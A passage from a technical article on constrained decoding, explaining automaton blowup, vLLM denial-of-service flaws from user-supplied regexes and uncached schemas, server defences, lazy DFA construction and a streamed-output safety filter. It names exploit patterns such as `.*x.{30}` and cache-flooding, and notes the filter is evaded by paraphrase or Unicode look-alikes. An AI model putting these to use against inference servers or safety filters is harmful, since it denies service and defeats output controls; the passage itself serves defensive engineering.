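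A developer's test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, fits a budget of this kind. In *Unexpected InvalidArgument error for large response_schema*, the developer reports that a schema with 42 properties always worked when each name had 34 letters, but failed with a 43rd property or with one more letter in each name. The accepted schema had 1,428 letters in its names, while the rejected ones had 1,462 and 1,470. Google's service treats properties as optional unless the schema marks them as required. If these were optional and each had doubled the number of states, the accepted schema would have needed trillions of states. Another developer in the thread could send a much larger schema through Vertex AI than through AI Studio, a different Google service, so the budget depends on the service as well as the schema.

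Linear growth can exceed a memory budget if the engine stores a mask for every state. OpenAI allows a schema up to 120,000 characters in its names and values, and encoding that many takes roughly 120,000 states. At 16,000 bytes each, the masks would fill about 1.9 GB.

Anthropic says that each optional parameter "roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space" and that union types make the work of compilation grow exponentially. But its service writes keys in a fixed order, with the required ones first, so the smallest DFA doesn't double, because it only has to track the last key written. If several optional names begin with the same letters, the DFA must track the last key while it reads those letters, which takes at most one copy of the names per key. For 24 optional names of 20 characters, that is at most 24 × 480 = 11,520 states, compared with 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, if every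 name doubled the total.

The doubling therefore probably comes from the compiler. A compiler might write out the rest of the object twice for each optional key, once for outputs with the key and once for outputs without it. The two copies permit nearly the same endings, so minimization would merge most of their states, but only after the compiler had built them. Anthropic doesn't describe its compiler in enough detail to confirm this.

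OpenAI's rules support the same conclusion. They require every field to be present and tell developers to represent an optional one as a union with `null`, so a customer can send hundreds of nullable fields to OpenAI but only 16 to Anthropic. In a DFA, the text `null` and an ordinary value lead to the same next state, so each such field adds only a few states. The number of states grows exponentially only when a choice affects what is allowed later, as in the function-call schema from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, where at least one of several pairs of keys had to be complete.

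Limits on the schema's text are a rough substitute for limits on the automaton. If each optional parameter doubles the states for its own tool, four tools with six optional parameters each need 4 × 2⁶ = 256 units of space, while one tool with 24 needs 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Both requests fall within Anthropic's limit of 24 optional parameters, which may be one reason Anthropic also needs an internal limit on the compiled size.

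### When the user supplies the pattern

Some servers also accept regular expressions from their users. In vLLM, a client can put one in the request parameter `structured_outputs.regex`. The expression must match the whole output, so `x.{99}y` is harmless there, because the match can start only at the first character. But `.*x.{30}` requires the 31st character from the end to be `x`. The output could end at any point, so a DFA has to record which of the last 31 characters were `x`. This eight-character expression needs 2³¹ states, more than two billion. At 1 KB per state, the transitions alone would take over two terabytes.

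A user who can choose the pattern can therefore occupy a server for hours by sending a few bytes. On 6 July 2026, the vLLM project disclosed such a flaw, numbered CVE-2026-55574 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), versions before 0.24.0 passed the user's expression to the XGrammar and Outlines backends without a time limit, so one request could hang an inference worker indefinitely. The attacker needed no account and no action by another user. The flaw scores 8.7 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the standard severity scale, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) gives 7.5 on version 3.1. Both scores reflect only lost availability, since the attack neither reveals nor changes data. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) lists no known exploitation at the time of disclosure.

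In its published explanation of the flaw, GitLab says that patterns like `(a+)+b` hang the worker but wrongly attributes this to exponential growth in the number of DFA states. That pattern compiles to a DFA with only four states and is slow only in backtracking matchers.

Backtracking doesn't explain a hang in Outlines either. Before compiling an expression, vLLM checks it with the parser from Python's backtracking regular-expression engine. The check only parses the expression and never matches it against a text, so no backtracking occurs. It rejects lookaround, backreferences, word boundaries and some uses of anchors, but it doesn't estimate the number of states. Both `(a+)+b` and `.*x.{30}` pass the check.

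vLLM's code for the Outlines backend shows where a hang could occur. The backend turns a JSON schema into a regular expression, or takes the user's expression as it is, and then builds Outlines' index for the whole vocabulary. Before the fix, this step had no time limit. It needs the complete DFA, so an expression like `.*x.{30}` would keep it running until memory ran out.

vLLM's fix added a function that runs a compilation step in a separate thread and returns an error if the step exceeds a time limit. For XGrammar, the function applies to a different step, the conversion of the expression into XGrammar's own grammar format while the server validates the request. The missing time limit was a real flaw, but `(a+)+b` is poor evidence for it. Converting six characters should not take long, and if the conversion did hang, the cause was a fault in the converter. The comments in the new function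 repeat the claim about `(a+)+b`, but neither they nor the vulnerability records give a measured time for it.

### What the time limit leaves open

When the time limit expires, vLLM's function tries to cancel the task, stops waiting for it and reports an error to the user. But Python can't cancel a thread that is already running, so the abandoned compilation keeps using a processor core and memory until it finishes, which may never happen if the pattern is exponential. Each guarded call starts its own thread, and the function doesn't limit how many abandoned compilations can accumulate. If a compiler written in another language holds Python's global lock while it works, the waiting thread can't resume to report the timeout. An administrator can also turn off the time limit by setting it to zero or less.

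In the patched validation code for XGrammar, vLLM applies the limit to regular expressions but not to JSON schemas, lists of choices or grammars. A JSON schema can itself contain regular expressions under the keyword `pattern`, which isn't on vLLM's list of unsupported schema features.

The developers had also missed lm-format-enforcer, another library vLLM can use. In August 2026 they disclosed that it still compiled users' expressions without a limit. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), an unauthenticated request could occupy a processor core and stall the part of the engine that handles structured output. The flaw has a severity score of 5.3, and version 0.26.0 fixes it.

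After validation, vLLM normally compiles the grammar in a pool of threads inside the engine process, with one thread for every two processor cores. A comment in the code justifies this number by assuming that compilation alone would never dominate processor use. This assumption holds for ordinary schemas, but hostile ones can violate it. On a 16-core machine, eight compilations that never end would occupy the whole pool, and every later request that needs a grammar would wait.

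### Many small schemas

An attacker can also exhaust a server's memory with schemas that each compile quickly. In April 2025 the vLLM project disclosed that XGrammar kept every compiled grammar in a built-in memory cache with no size limit. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) describes the attack as a stream of very short requests, each with a different schema. The schemas can differ by only one property name, and each request adds a cache entry until the server runs out of memory.

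If each compiled schema takes 1 MB and a client sends 100 new ones per second, the cache fills 64 GB in under 11 minutes, even though no single schema exceeds any limit on states or compilation time. The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.4, and has a severity score of 6.5. Choosing another default backend did not always prevent it, because vLLM's older engine let users select XGrammar for individual requests.

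vLLM now gives XGrammar's cache a maximum size in bytes, which an administrator can set, as the code in vLLM's *backend_xgrammar* shows. For Outlines, vLLM keeps the 128 most recently used indexes in memory by default. That limits the number of entries but not their size. Willard and Louf's index for a Python grammar took about 50 MB, and 128 indexes of that size would take 6.4 GB. vLLM can also store Outlines indexes on disk without any limit, and it prints a warning not to use this option with untrusted clients.

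### Controls for a server that accepts patterns

A server can reject some patterns before building an automaton, for example by multiplying nested repetition counts and refusing the pattern if the product is too large. A compiler can also check for known shapes such as `.*x.{30}`, but a hostile user can vary them. The reliable method is to count states during construction and stop at a fixed limit.

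The state limit depends on the available memory. With 1 KB of transitions and a 16,000-byte mask per state, a budget of 256 MB covers about 15,000 states. The exact-gap ban rule would compile up to *k* = 12, which needs 8,192 live states, and fail from *k* = 13, which needs 16,384. The limit has to apply to the sets found by subset construction, before minimization. It will therefore reject some rules whose final DFA is tiny, such as a ban on gaps of at most 19 characters when the compiler starts from an unsuitable NFA. It will also reject large but harmless lists of values unless the compiler stores their masks in a shorter form.

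A time limit is useful for steps other than building states, such as computing masks or parsing the schema, but it is weak protection on its own. A compiler that creates a million states per second at 1 KB each can fill 180 GB within Anthropic's limit of 180 seconds. Time limits are also less predictable than state limits, because the same schema may compile on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. An attacker can also use the full time allowance repeatedly. One hundred requests that each run for 180 seconds on one core use five hours of processor time, so the server also has to limit how many new schemas each customer can compile at once.

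To enforce either limit, the server should run the compiler in a separate process with its own memory cap. The operating system can kill a process at any moment and recover everything it used, but it can't do this for a thread. A separate process also contains crashes. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48943*, an invalid regular expression could crash the whole vLLM server in versions from 0.8.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. With the compiler in its own process, only that request would have failed. Copying the finished automaton into the engine takes some extra time.

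The cache needs a limit in bytes and a rule for discarding old entries. If all customers share it, one of them can push out everyone else's schemas by sending many new ones, and the others must wait for theirs to compile again. Giving each customer a separate share prevents this. The server can also record which patterns exceeded the state limit, to avoid trying to compile them again. Caching also affects privacy, and Anthropic tells customers not to put patients' health information into property names, permitted values or patterns, because cached schemas don't receive the same protection as messages.

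An operator can compile its ban rule before the service opens and inspect the result, so the rule alone doesn't create this security problem. The problem returns if the server merges the rule with each user's schema into one DFA. The merged automaton can have as many states as the product of the two state counts, so a user can choose a schema that pushes it over the limit. The server must then refuse the request, because falling back to the schema alone would let any user switch off the ban rule by sending a large enough schema.

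## Building the deterministic automaton during decoding

A compiler with a state limit may reject a rule because of states that no output would ever reach. Lazy subset construction builds a DFA state only when the text, or the search for allowed tokens, reaches it. The engine starts with the NFA, the current set of active NFA states and an empty transition cache, which will hold the sets and transitions it has already computed. For each character, it does the following:

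1. Look up the current set and the character in the cache. If the cache has an entry, move to the stored set.
2. Otherwise, compute the next set from the NFA, as the ordinary subset construction would.
3. Store the result if there is room. If the cache is full, either flush it (delete everything except the current set) or bypass it (use the result without storing it).

A stored transition is always the one that the engine would have computed, so flushing and bypassing affect the speed but never the verdict.

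The table shows the `x`…`y` rule with *k* = 2 applied to the text `taxi taxi`. The engine treats all characters other than `x` and `y` alike.

| Character | `t` | `a` | `x` | `i` | space | `t` | `a` | `x` | `i` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set reached | {0} | {0} | {0, 1} | {0, 2} | {0, 3} | {0} | {0} | {0, 1} | {0, 2} |
| Transition | new | cached | new | new | new | new | cached | cached | cached |

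The engine computes five transitions, reuses four, and visits only four of the eight live sets. With *k* = 20, the engine visits eight of the 2,097,152 live sets on the same text and takes only one transition from the cache, because each `x` matters for the next 21 characters. After 21 characters without an `x`, the engine is always back in {0}.

Text-search tools already work this way. Moseley and colleagues describe Google's RE2 library and the Unix tool grep as NFA simulators that build DFA states on the fly and cache them. The documentation of the Rust library regex-automata guarantees that its lazy DFA builds at most one new state per byte searched and never exceeds a fixed amount of memory. Most bytes reuse existing transitions, so searching can be almost as fast as with a fully compiled DFA. If the cache is too small, the library may reset it so often that searching becomes much slower.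 For patterns with a very large DFA, the documentation therefore recommends a bigger cache or plain NFA simulation.

### A release filter with a transition cache

A release filter follows only one text, so it needs at most one new transition per character. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes such a filter for the streamed output of Bee, a product of the Singapore company HEOSSI. Frost is HEOSSI's founder and chief technology officer and declares that the company may benefit commercially from the publication.

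The filter's policy is a list of families with two patterns each. The filter blocks the stream once both patterns in any family have matched somewhere in the text. It checks each chunk before sending it and withholds the chunk that completes the second match. It can't take back chunks it has already sent, so the user may have seen the beginning of a forbidden passage.

Whole-word patterns complicate this because the next chunk can undo a match. Suppose one family has patterns for the whole words `color` and `shape`. If the first chunk is `color`, the first pattern matches. If the second chunk is `s` and a space, the word becomes `colors` and the match disappears. If the third chunk is `color` and a space, the match becomes permanent, and if the fourth is `shape`, the filter withholds it. At the end of each chunk, the filter checks for matches as if the text were finished, but it records a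 match permanently only if no later character can undo it.

Frost proves that this filter makes the same decision at each chunk boundary as one that rescans the whole text, up to and including the first block. The result holds for every policy in a restricted pattern language and every way of cutting a text into chunks. The proof first shows, by induction over the characters, that the stored sets always agree with those of a fresh search. Both filters therefore find the same patterns at every boundary, select the same family and withhold the same chunk. Since a cached transition is identical to a computed one, the result also holds with a cache of any size. Incremental matching is a classical technique, as Frost acknowledges, but the proof is new for this combination of paired patterns, reversible matches and a decision before each release.

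The tests compared the lazy Python filter, a Python version that rescans, and a lazy TypeScript version. For the company's private policy, they covered 1,653 ways of splitting 37 chosen examples and 100,000 random splits of generated texts. For a public substitute policy, they covered 345 and 100,000 splits, respectively. The three versions agreed in all 201,998 cases.

Each stream can cache up to 4,096 transitions, and the filter bypasses the cache once it is full. In the tests, the private policy used at most 364 entries and the public one at most 248, but these low numbers depend on the patterns. Under the exact-gap rule with *k* = 20, a random text of `x`s and `a`s would fill the cache after about 4,100 characters. The filter would then keep those entries, most of them useless, even if ordinary text followed. Flushing the cache instead would make room for new entries.

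Frost also timed the Python versions on a 16,384-character text with no matches. The table gives median times in milliseconds for the whole text.

| Characters per chunk | Lazy, with cache | Lazy, without cache | Rescanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 | 227.9 | 769.5 |
| 32 | 31.4 | 216.9 | 192.7 |
| 64 | 30.2 | 216.5 | 96.6 |
| 128 | 29.6 | 213.2 | 48.4 |
| 512 | 29.4 | 209.0 | 12.4 |

With chunks of 64 characters, the cache makes the lazy filter seven times faster, and rescanning takes three times as long as the cached filter. With chunks of 512, rescanning is more than twice as fast as the cached filter, because it reads about 270,000 characters instead of 2.1 million. Rescanning also uses Python's built-in regular-expression engine, which is compiled code. It takes about 46 nanoseconds per character, compared with 1.8 microseconds for the lazy filter, which is written in Python. At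 these speeds, rescanning is faster if the text arrives in fewer than about 77 chunks. A lazy filter in a compiled language would probably be faster than rescanning at all five chunk sizes.

All timings come from one machine, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them. The filter enforces only what its patterns express, so it misses paraphrases. It also doesn't normalise Unicode, so a writer can evade it with letters that look like the forbidden ones.

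### Derivatives

An engine can also build DFA states lazily without an NFA. Janusz Brzozowski introduced the method in 1964, and Owens, Reppy and Turon, in *Regular-expression derivatives reexamined* (2009), brought it back to the attention of programmers. The derivative of a language $L$ with respect to a character $a$ describes what may still follow after $a$:

$$\partial_a L = \{v : av \in L\}.$$

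The derivative of `ab*` with respect to `a`, for instance, is `b*`, and with respect to `b` it is $\emptyset$, because no string in the language begins with `b`. For a regular language, the derivative is also regular, and a few rules produce an expression for it:

$$\partial_a(R|S) = \partial_a R \,|\, \partial_a S, \qquad \partial_a(R^*) = (\partial_a R)R^*, \qquad \partial_a(\neg R) = \neg(\partial_a R).$$

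Here $\neg R$ stands for every string that doesn't match $R$. The derivative of $RS$ is $(\partial_a R)S$, with $\partial_a S$ as an alternative if $R$ can match the empty string. To test a text, the engine takes the derivative for each character in turn and checks whether the final expression can match the empty string.

For the exact-gap rule with *k* = 1, let $F = \Sigma^* x \Sigma y \Sigma^*$ be the forbidden texts. The filter starts with $\neg F$ and reads `xay`:

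- After `x`, the expression is $\neg(F \,|\, \Sigma y \Sigma^*)$.
- After `xa`, it is $\neg(F \,|\, y \Sigma^*)$.
- After `xay`, it is $\neg(F \,|\, \Sigma^*)$, which simplifies to $\emptyset$ because $\Sigma^*$ already covers every text.

The live expressions correspond to the sets {0}, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. For general *k*, the expression contains at most *k* + 1 alternatives besides $F$, one for each running attempt. Any NFA for the allowed texts needs at least $2^{k+1}$ states, so derivatives are much more compact for rules that forbid something. The derivative of an intersection is just as simple to compute, since it is the intersection of the parts' derivatives.

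The engine has to detect when two expressions are equivalent, or it may create new states indefinitely. An exact test is impractical because, for expressions with intersection and complement, its worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Owens and colleagues therefore apply simple algebraic rules, such as $R|R = R$ and $R|S = S|R$, which are enough to keep the number of states finite. Using derivatives and a longer list of rules, they compiled 17 specifications in full. The resulting DFAs were minimal for 15 of them and 4% and 39% larger than minimal for the other two. For the specification with the 39% excess, their system took less than a second, while another group's system that tests exact equivalence took 18 minutes.

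Derivatives also let an engine put off expanding counted repetitions. For `.{5000}`, the engine of Moseley and colleagues stores the counter as a number and lowers it by one with each character instead of making 5,000 copies in advance, so a long repetition takes up space only as the text reaches it.

### Lazy token masks in LLGuidance

LLGuidance uses derivatives to compute token masks. Its lexer, the component that divides the output into units such as strings and numbers, represents each state as a set of expressions, one for every kind of unit that is still possible. During the walk through the token trie, the lexer looks up most transitions in a table. If a transition is missing, the lexer takes the derivative of each expression, discards those that can no longer match, and stores the new state. A separate parser controls how the units nest, but the walk uses it for only 0.1 to 1% of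 the tokens.

According to its developers, LLGuidance averages about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start on MaskBench, a benchmark of JSON schemas. The average mask therefore takes less time than even the lower limit of the 0.1 to 10 millisecond budget.

A full walk over the token trie would take much longer than 50 microseconds, so LLGuidance usually avoids it by dividing the vocabulary into slices, such as all tokens of one to ten ordinary characters. Inside a JSON string with no length limit, every token in that slice is legal, so the engine copies a stored mask for the slice and walks only the remaining tokens. If the string may contain at most 20 more characters, the engine can still use the slice for tokens of up to 10 characters, but not the one for up to 30. The developers report the following figures for about two million masks.

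| Share of vocabulary allowed | Slices used | Share of masks | Average time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | no | 44.6% | 28 µs |
| 2% to 85% | no | 1.1% | 576 µs |
| over 85% | no | 0.5% | 1,577 µs |
| over 85% | yes | 53.8% | 61 µs |

Masks that allow many tokens and don't use a slice make up 1.6% of the total but take 24% of the time. A ban rule produces such masks at nearly every step unless the engine has a suitable slice.

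In version 1.7.6 of the llguidance source code, a caller can also limit the lexer's number of states and amount of computation. The computation limit is in units called fuel, each worth roughly 100 nanoseconds, so 100,000 units allow about 10 milliseconds. When the lexer reaches either limit, it enters an error state, and a server enforcing a ban rule must then end the reply.

### Why the total work stays polynomial

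An output of *n* characters leads through at most *n* + 1 sets, the start set and one more after each character. With lazy construction, a release filter therefore builds at most *n* + 1 states for that output, even if the full DFA has $2^{100}$ states.

A masking filter also checks continuations that the model never writes. At each step, it walks the token trie from the current set, in the worst case reaching a different set at every node. If the trie has *N* nodes and the output has *T* tokens, the engine needs at most *TN* transitions. The tokens that the model chooses add no further transitions, because the walk already covers their paths.

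Finally, the engine can compute a new transition by following each NFA transition at most once, so the time is proportional to the NFA's size *m*. Multiplying these numbers gives a total proportional to

$$T \cdot N \cdot m,$$

with no exponential term. This is the same bound as for plain NFA simulation, so the cache isn't what makes the problem tractable. It saves time when the text or the walk returns to a set that the engine has seen before.

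For example, the exact-gap rule with *k* = 20 has an NFA with 23 states, and the trie of the Qwen3.5 models has 590,000 nodes. Suppose computing and storing one new transition takes a microsecond, a generous allowance for an NFA of this size. If every node required a new transition, a single mask would take 590 milliseconds, far beyond the time budget.

But most of the nodes lead to the same few sets. Starting from a given set, the set after the first *j* characters of a token depends only on which of those characters are `x`. Suppose that no token is longer than 16 characters or contains more than two `x`s. The number of different sets that the walk can reach is then at most

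$$\sum_{j=1}^{16} \left(1 + j + \frac{j(j-1)}{2}\right) = 832.$$

The engine has to distinguish three kinds of character, so it computes about 2,500 transitions, which takes 2.5 milliseconds. The walk takes about another 2.5 milliseconds, so the mask is ready in about 5 milliseconds. Real vocabularies also contain longer tokens and longer runs of `x`, but these add relatively few sets.

For a 500-token reply, this takes at most 2.5 seconds of processor time, most of which can overlap with the model's computation. Precomputing every mask would take about an hour and a half. With *k* = 99, precomputation is impossible, but the lazy filter takes hardly any longer than before because the set of active states still fits in two machine words.

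However, the cache can grow quickly. If every step added 832 new sets, 500 steps would add 416,000. At 1 KB of transitions each, they would take over 400 MB. Grouping the byte values into three kinds reduces the transitions to 12 bytes per set, but an engine that serves many users still needs to limit the cache size.

### Adversarial text

A user can try to defeat the cache by asking the model to repeat a text in which the sets never recur. For the exact-gap rule, a de Bruijn sequence is such a text. It contains every possible pattern of a given length once before it repeats, so with 21-letter patterns of `x` and `a`, the engine reaches a new set at each of the next two million characters. The slowdown is limited because the engine falls back to plain NFA simulation. In Frost's benchmark, the filter took about 13 microseconds per character without a cache, seven times as long as with one.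 In the masking example, the estimate of 5 milliseconds already assumes that every set in the walk is new.

A better engine is unlikely to remove this worst case for all patterns. For a pattern of length *m* and a text of length *n*, NFA simulation takes time proportional to *mn*, and the best known algorithms improve on this only by a factor of roughly $\log^{1.5} n$. *Which Regular Expression Patterns are Hard to Match?* (Backurs and Indyk, 2015) proves that, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), certain simple types of pattern, including sequences of optional repetitions such as `a*ab*`, cannot be matched in time $(mn)^{1-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. This bound includes the time to prepare the pattern, so it is consistent with a compiled DFA reading a text in *n* steps.

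Roughly, SETH is the hypothesis that as the clauses of a logical formula get longer, no algorithm for deciding whether the formula can be true stays substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments to its *n* variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. These algorithms remove one reason to believe the consequences of SETH, but as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, they don't make those consequences false.

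The proof by Backurs and Indyk starts from the Orthogonal Vectors problem rather than directly from SETH. The problem is to decide whether two lists of vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same position. The obvious method compares all pairs, and under the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture no algorithm is faster by a fixed power of the list length.

The reduction is easiest to see for patterns made of several alternatives. It turns each vector in the first list into an alternative by replacing every 1 with `0` and every 0 with `[01]`, then joins the alternatives with `|`. The vectors 101 and 110 become `0[01]0|00[01]`. The second list becomes the text, such as `011#010`. The pattern matches `010` because 101 and 010 are orthogonal. A much faster way to match such patterns would therefore also solve Orthogonal Vectors much faster.

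SETH implies the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, but nobody has shown the reverse. Chukhin states in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) that the conjecture remains open and that the new algorithms are not known to refute it. For *n* vectors with $c \log n$ positions each, the best known algorithm takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, so its advantage over comparing all pairs shrinks as *c* grows.

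The conjecture also has some support from hypotheses that were not refuted in October. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists as still open the hypothesis that deciding satisfiability for formulas with $n$ variables and clauses of unlimited length takes nearly $2^n$ time, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of clauses. If someone could solve Orthogonal Vectors much faster, this hypothesis would fail. The reduction splits a formula's variables into two halves and creates a vector for every assignment to each half, with a 1 for every clause that the assignment doesn't satisfy. Two orthogonal vectors, one from each half, then give an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

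*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same construction with a hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses grow slowly with the number of variables. The hypothesis implies that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for deterministic algorithms when the number of positions is a power of $\log n$, which is enough for the reduction above. Other researchers proposed the hypothesis only in 2026, so it has had little scrutiny.

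The lower bound for regular expressions therefore still depends on a plausible conjecture, though the case for it is weaker than before. If the conjecture is false, a faster matching method might exist, which would only help lazy filters.

### Batches and large NFAs

Servers usually run the model on many replies in a single batch. The next run can't begin until every reply has its mask, so the slowest mask delays the whole batch. In the MaskBench figures, only 0.5% of masks belong to the group that takes 1,577 microseconds on average. But if such masks occur independently across a batch of 256 replies, the chance that at least one reply needs one at a given step is $1 - 0.995^{256}$, or about 72%.

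A ban rule makes this worse, because every reply may need a full walk at every step. At 2.5 milliseconds each, 256 walks take 640 milliseconds of processor time, or 40 milliseconds on 16 cores. That is four times the largest budget, even if all the transitions are already cached. An engine can avoid many of these walks by also storing finished masks. All replies under the same rule can share these masks, and the mask for {0} applies whenever the text has no recent `x`.

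A slice suited to the rule would also speed up mask computation. Under the exact-gap rule, a token without a `y` can never complete a match, so it is always legal, and the engine needs to walk only the tokens that contain a `y`. If these make up a tenth of the trie, the 256 masks take 4 milliseconds on 16 cores. LLGuidance's documented slices are tailored to JSON strings, so a developer would have to add this one.

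Lazy construction also doesn't shrink an NFA that is too large. The NFA for `x.{5000}y` has 5,003 states, and up to 5,001 match attempts can run at the same time. If a walk needs 2,500 new transitions and each takes 5,000 one-nanosecond operations, they take 12.5 milliseconds to compute, which exceeds the budget. An NFA for `((a{1000}){1000}){1000}` has more than a billion states, so the engine would run out of time or memory before the first token. A derivative engine can store the three counters as numbers and start immediately.

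Derivatives help in the same way with requirements that can be met in any order. An NFA for a rule that requires 20 different letters needs at least $2^{20}$ states, but an expression can list the 20 requirements and join them with "and". When one of the letters first appears, its requirement is met and drops out of the expression. A text of *n* characters still produces at most *n* + 1 expressions. With intersections and complements, though, the engine may no longer be able to determine quickly whether an expression matches anything.

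### Deciding whether a legal ending exists

A mask must allow exactly those tokens after which the text is still a viable prefix. This is easy to ensure for a format rule with an NFA. Before generation, the engine deletes every NFA state that can't lead to acceptance. Any non-empty set of the remaining states is then viable, so a token is illegal only if it leads to the empty set. Under a pure ban rule, every text without a match is viable.

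This shortcut doesn't work when a format rule is combined with a ban rule. Suppose the output must match `(x|z)[0-9]{2}y` and the exact-gap rule with *k* = 2 also applies. Every legal output begins with `z`, so the correct mask blocks `x` at the start. If the engine computes one mask for each rule and allows the tokens that appear in both, it will accept an initial `x`, because the format permits it and the ban rule has not yet been matched. After `x12`, the format requires a `y` and the ban rule forbids it, so no token is left.

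To compute that mask, the engine must decide whether some ending completes the format without completing a forbidden match. This problem is PSPACE-complete in general. To see why, take any NFA $A$ over the letters `a` and `b`. Let the format rule require `<`, then any text of `a`s and `b`s, then `>`. Let the ban rule forbid `<`, then a text that $A$ accepts, then `>`. A legal output exists exactly when $A$ rejects at least one text. So an engine that could always compute the first mask quickly could also quickly decide whether an NFA accepts every text, which is PSPACE-complete.

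Lazy construction doesn't avoid this difficulty. The bound of *n* + 1 sets applies only to the text already written, but viability depends on all the texts that could follow. An engine can search forward from the current pair of sets, one for the format and one for the ban, until it finds a legal ending. A breadth-first search may find a short ending quickly. But if no legal ending exists, the engine has to examine every pair it can reach, and there may be exponentially many. When both rules have small DFAs, as with a fixed-order schema and a short list of banned words, there are few enough pairs for the engine to compute in advance which ones can lead to a legal ending.

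llguidance tests each new derivative to see whether it still matches at least one string, and charges the cost to the same fuel limit as other work. If the fuel runs out during the test, the lexer enters its error state rather than guessing. The published notes for its derivative library, in Lib.rs' *Derivative based regex matcher*, still list this test for intersections and complements as unfinished, but they are probably out of date, since LLGuidance's documentation describes a check of exactly this form for its slices.

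An engine that skips the test and combines separate masks still never releases a forbidden match. However, the model may reach a dead end, as with `x12`, and the server must then discard the reply or go back to an earlier token. That may be acceptable for a safety rule, but a user who needs valid JSON no longer has a guarantee that every partial output can be completed.

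## Filters written as context-free grammars

JSON arrays can be nested to any depth. No finite automaton can check that their brackets match, because it would have to track how many are still open. The texts `[`, `[[`, `[[[` and so on each need a different number of closing brackets, so by the argument from shared endings each needs its own state, which would require infinitely many states.

Limiting the nesting depth makes the language regular, but its DFA can still grow exponentially with the depth. Suppose a rule permits only correctly nested round and square brackets, at most *d* levels deep. After `([`, the brackets must close in the order `]`, `)`, so a DFA needs a separate live state for every sequence of open brackets. There are $2^{d+1} - 1$ such sequences, which is 2,047 for ten levels and more than two billion for 30. An NFA needs just as many states, because the sequences and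 their matching endings form a fooling set. A program can instead store the open brackets in a stack, which is a list where entries are added and removed only at one end, called the top. For this rule, the stack needs at most *d* entries.

### Grammars and pushdown automata

A context-free grammar describes nested text by means of rules that can refer to themselves. *Attention Meets Reachability* defines it as $(N, \Sigma, P, S)$, where $N$ is a finite set of nonterminals (names for parts of a text), $\Sigma$ is the alphabet, $S$ is the nonterminal to start from, and $P$ is a finite set of rules. Each rule replaces one nonterminal with a sequence of symbols. For brackets of any depth, one nonterminal is enough:

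$$S \to (S)S \;\mid\; [S]S \;\mid\; \varepsilon.$$

To produce `([])`, we start with $S$, replace it with $(S)S$, replace the inner $S$ with $[S]S$, and replace every remaining $S$ with the empty string.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. Its transition function is

$$\delta: Q \times (\Sigma \cup \{\varepsilon\}) \times \Gamma \to \mathcal{P}(Q \times \Gamma^*),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of stack symbols. The machine looks at its state, the next character and the top of the stack, then moves to a new state and replaces the top symbol with any number of symbols. Every context-free grammar has an equivalent pushdown automaton. The one for brackets pushes `)` when it reads `(` and pushes `]` when it reads `[`. It accepts a closing bracket only if the same bracket is on top of the stack, and then removes it.

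| Text so far | Stack, top first | Legal next characters | Stop token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (empty) | `(` `[` | legal |
| `(` | `)` | `(` `[` `)` | illegal |
| `([` | `]` `)` | `(` `[` `]` | illegal |
| `([]` | `)` | `(` `[` `)` | illegal |
| `([])` | (empty) | `(` `[` | legal |

A token such as `])` is legal after `([` but not after `[`, although `]` is on top of the stack in both cases. A table with one mask for each pair of state and top symbol would therefore be wrong for some tokens.

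### Languages that no deterministic machine recognises

A pushdown automaton is deterministic if it never has more than one possible move. The bracket machine is deterministic, but some context-free languages have no deterministic pushdown automaton of any size. The subset construction can make any finite automaton deterministic, given enough memory. It doesn't work for pushdown automata because different choices of move can lead to different stacks, and the number of possible stacks is unlimited.

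The standard example is the set of even-length palindromes over `a` and `b`, which the grammar $S \to aSa \mid bSb \mid \varepsilon$ describes. A nondeterministic machine pushes each letter onto its stack, guesses when it has reached the middle, and then compares the remaining letters with the stack. A deterministic machine can't guess, and the letters read so far don't determine where the middle is, since `abba` may be the complete text or the first half of `abbaabba`.

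Suppose a deterministic machine recognised this language. Take any text and, among all its continuations, choose one that leaves the stack as short as possible. The stack never gets shorter than this afterwards, so the machine never reads anything below the current top symbol. Whether it accepts or rejects each ending therefore depends only on its state and that symbol. Longer and longer starting texts give infinitely many texts of this kind, but there are only finitely many pairs of state and top symbol, so two different texts *u* and *v* must share a pair. For every ending *z*, the machine then either accepts both *uz* and *vz* or rejects both.

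But some ending always makes a palindrome of one of *u* and *v* but not the other, so no such machine exists. If they have the same length, *u* reversed is such an ending. If *v* is longer, let *c* be the letter that *v* does not have in position |*u*| + 1. Then *cc* followed by *u* reversed completes *u* but not *v*.

The proof rules out one kind of machine, but a filter can still enforce the palindrome rule by other means. Any text of `a`s and `b`s becomes an even-length palindrome if its reverse follows it, so every token made of these letters is always legal. Only the stop token needs a check, which a program can do by comparing the text with its reverse.

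No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether an equivalent deterministic pushdown automaton exists. When one does exist, no computable function of the nondeterministic pushdown automaton's size bounds the size of the smallest equivalent deterministic one. For finite automata there is such a bound, since every *n*-state NFA has an equivalent DFA with at most $2^n$ states.

Context-free filters are also harder to combine. A pushdown automaton can run alongside a ban rule's DFA because only the pushdown automaton needs a stack, and the combination is still a pushdown automaton. Two grammars may need two stacks, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether any text satisfies both. An engine that enforces two grammars therefore can't always compute even the first exact mask.

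### Lexer and parser

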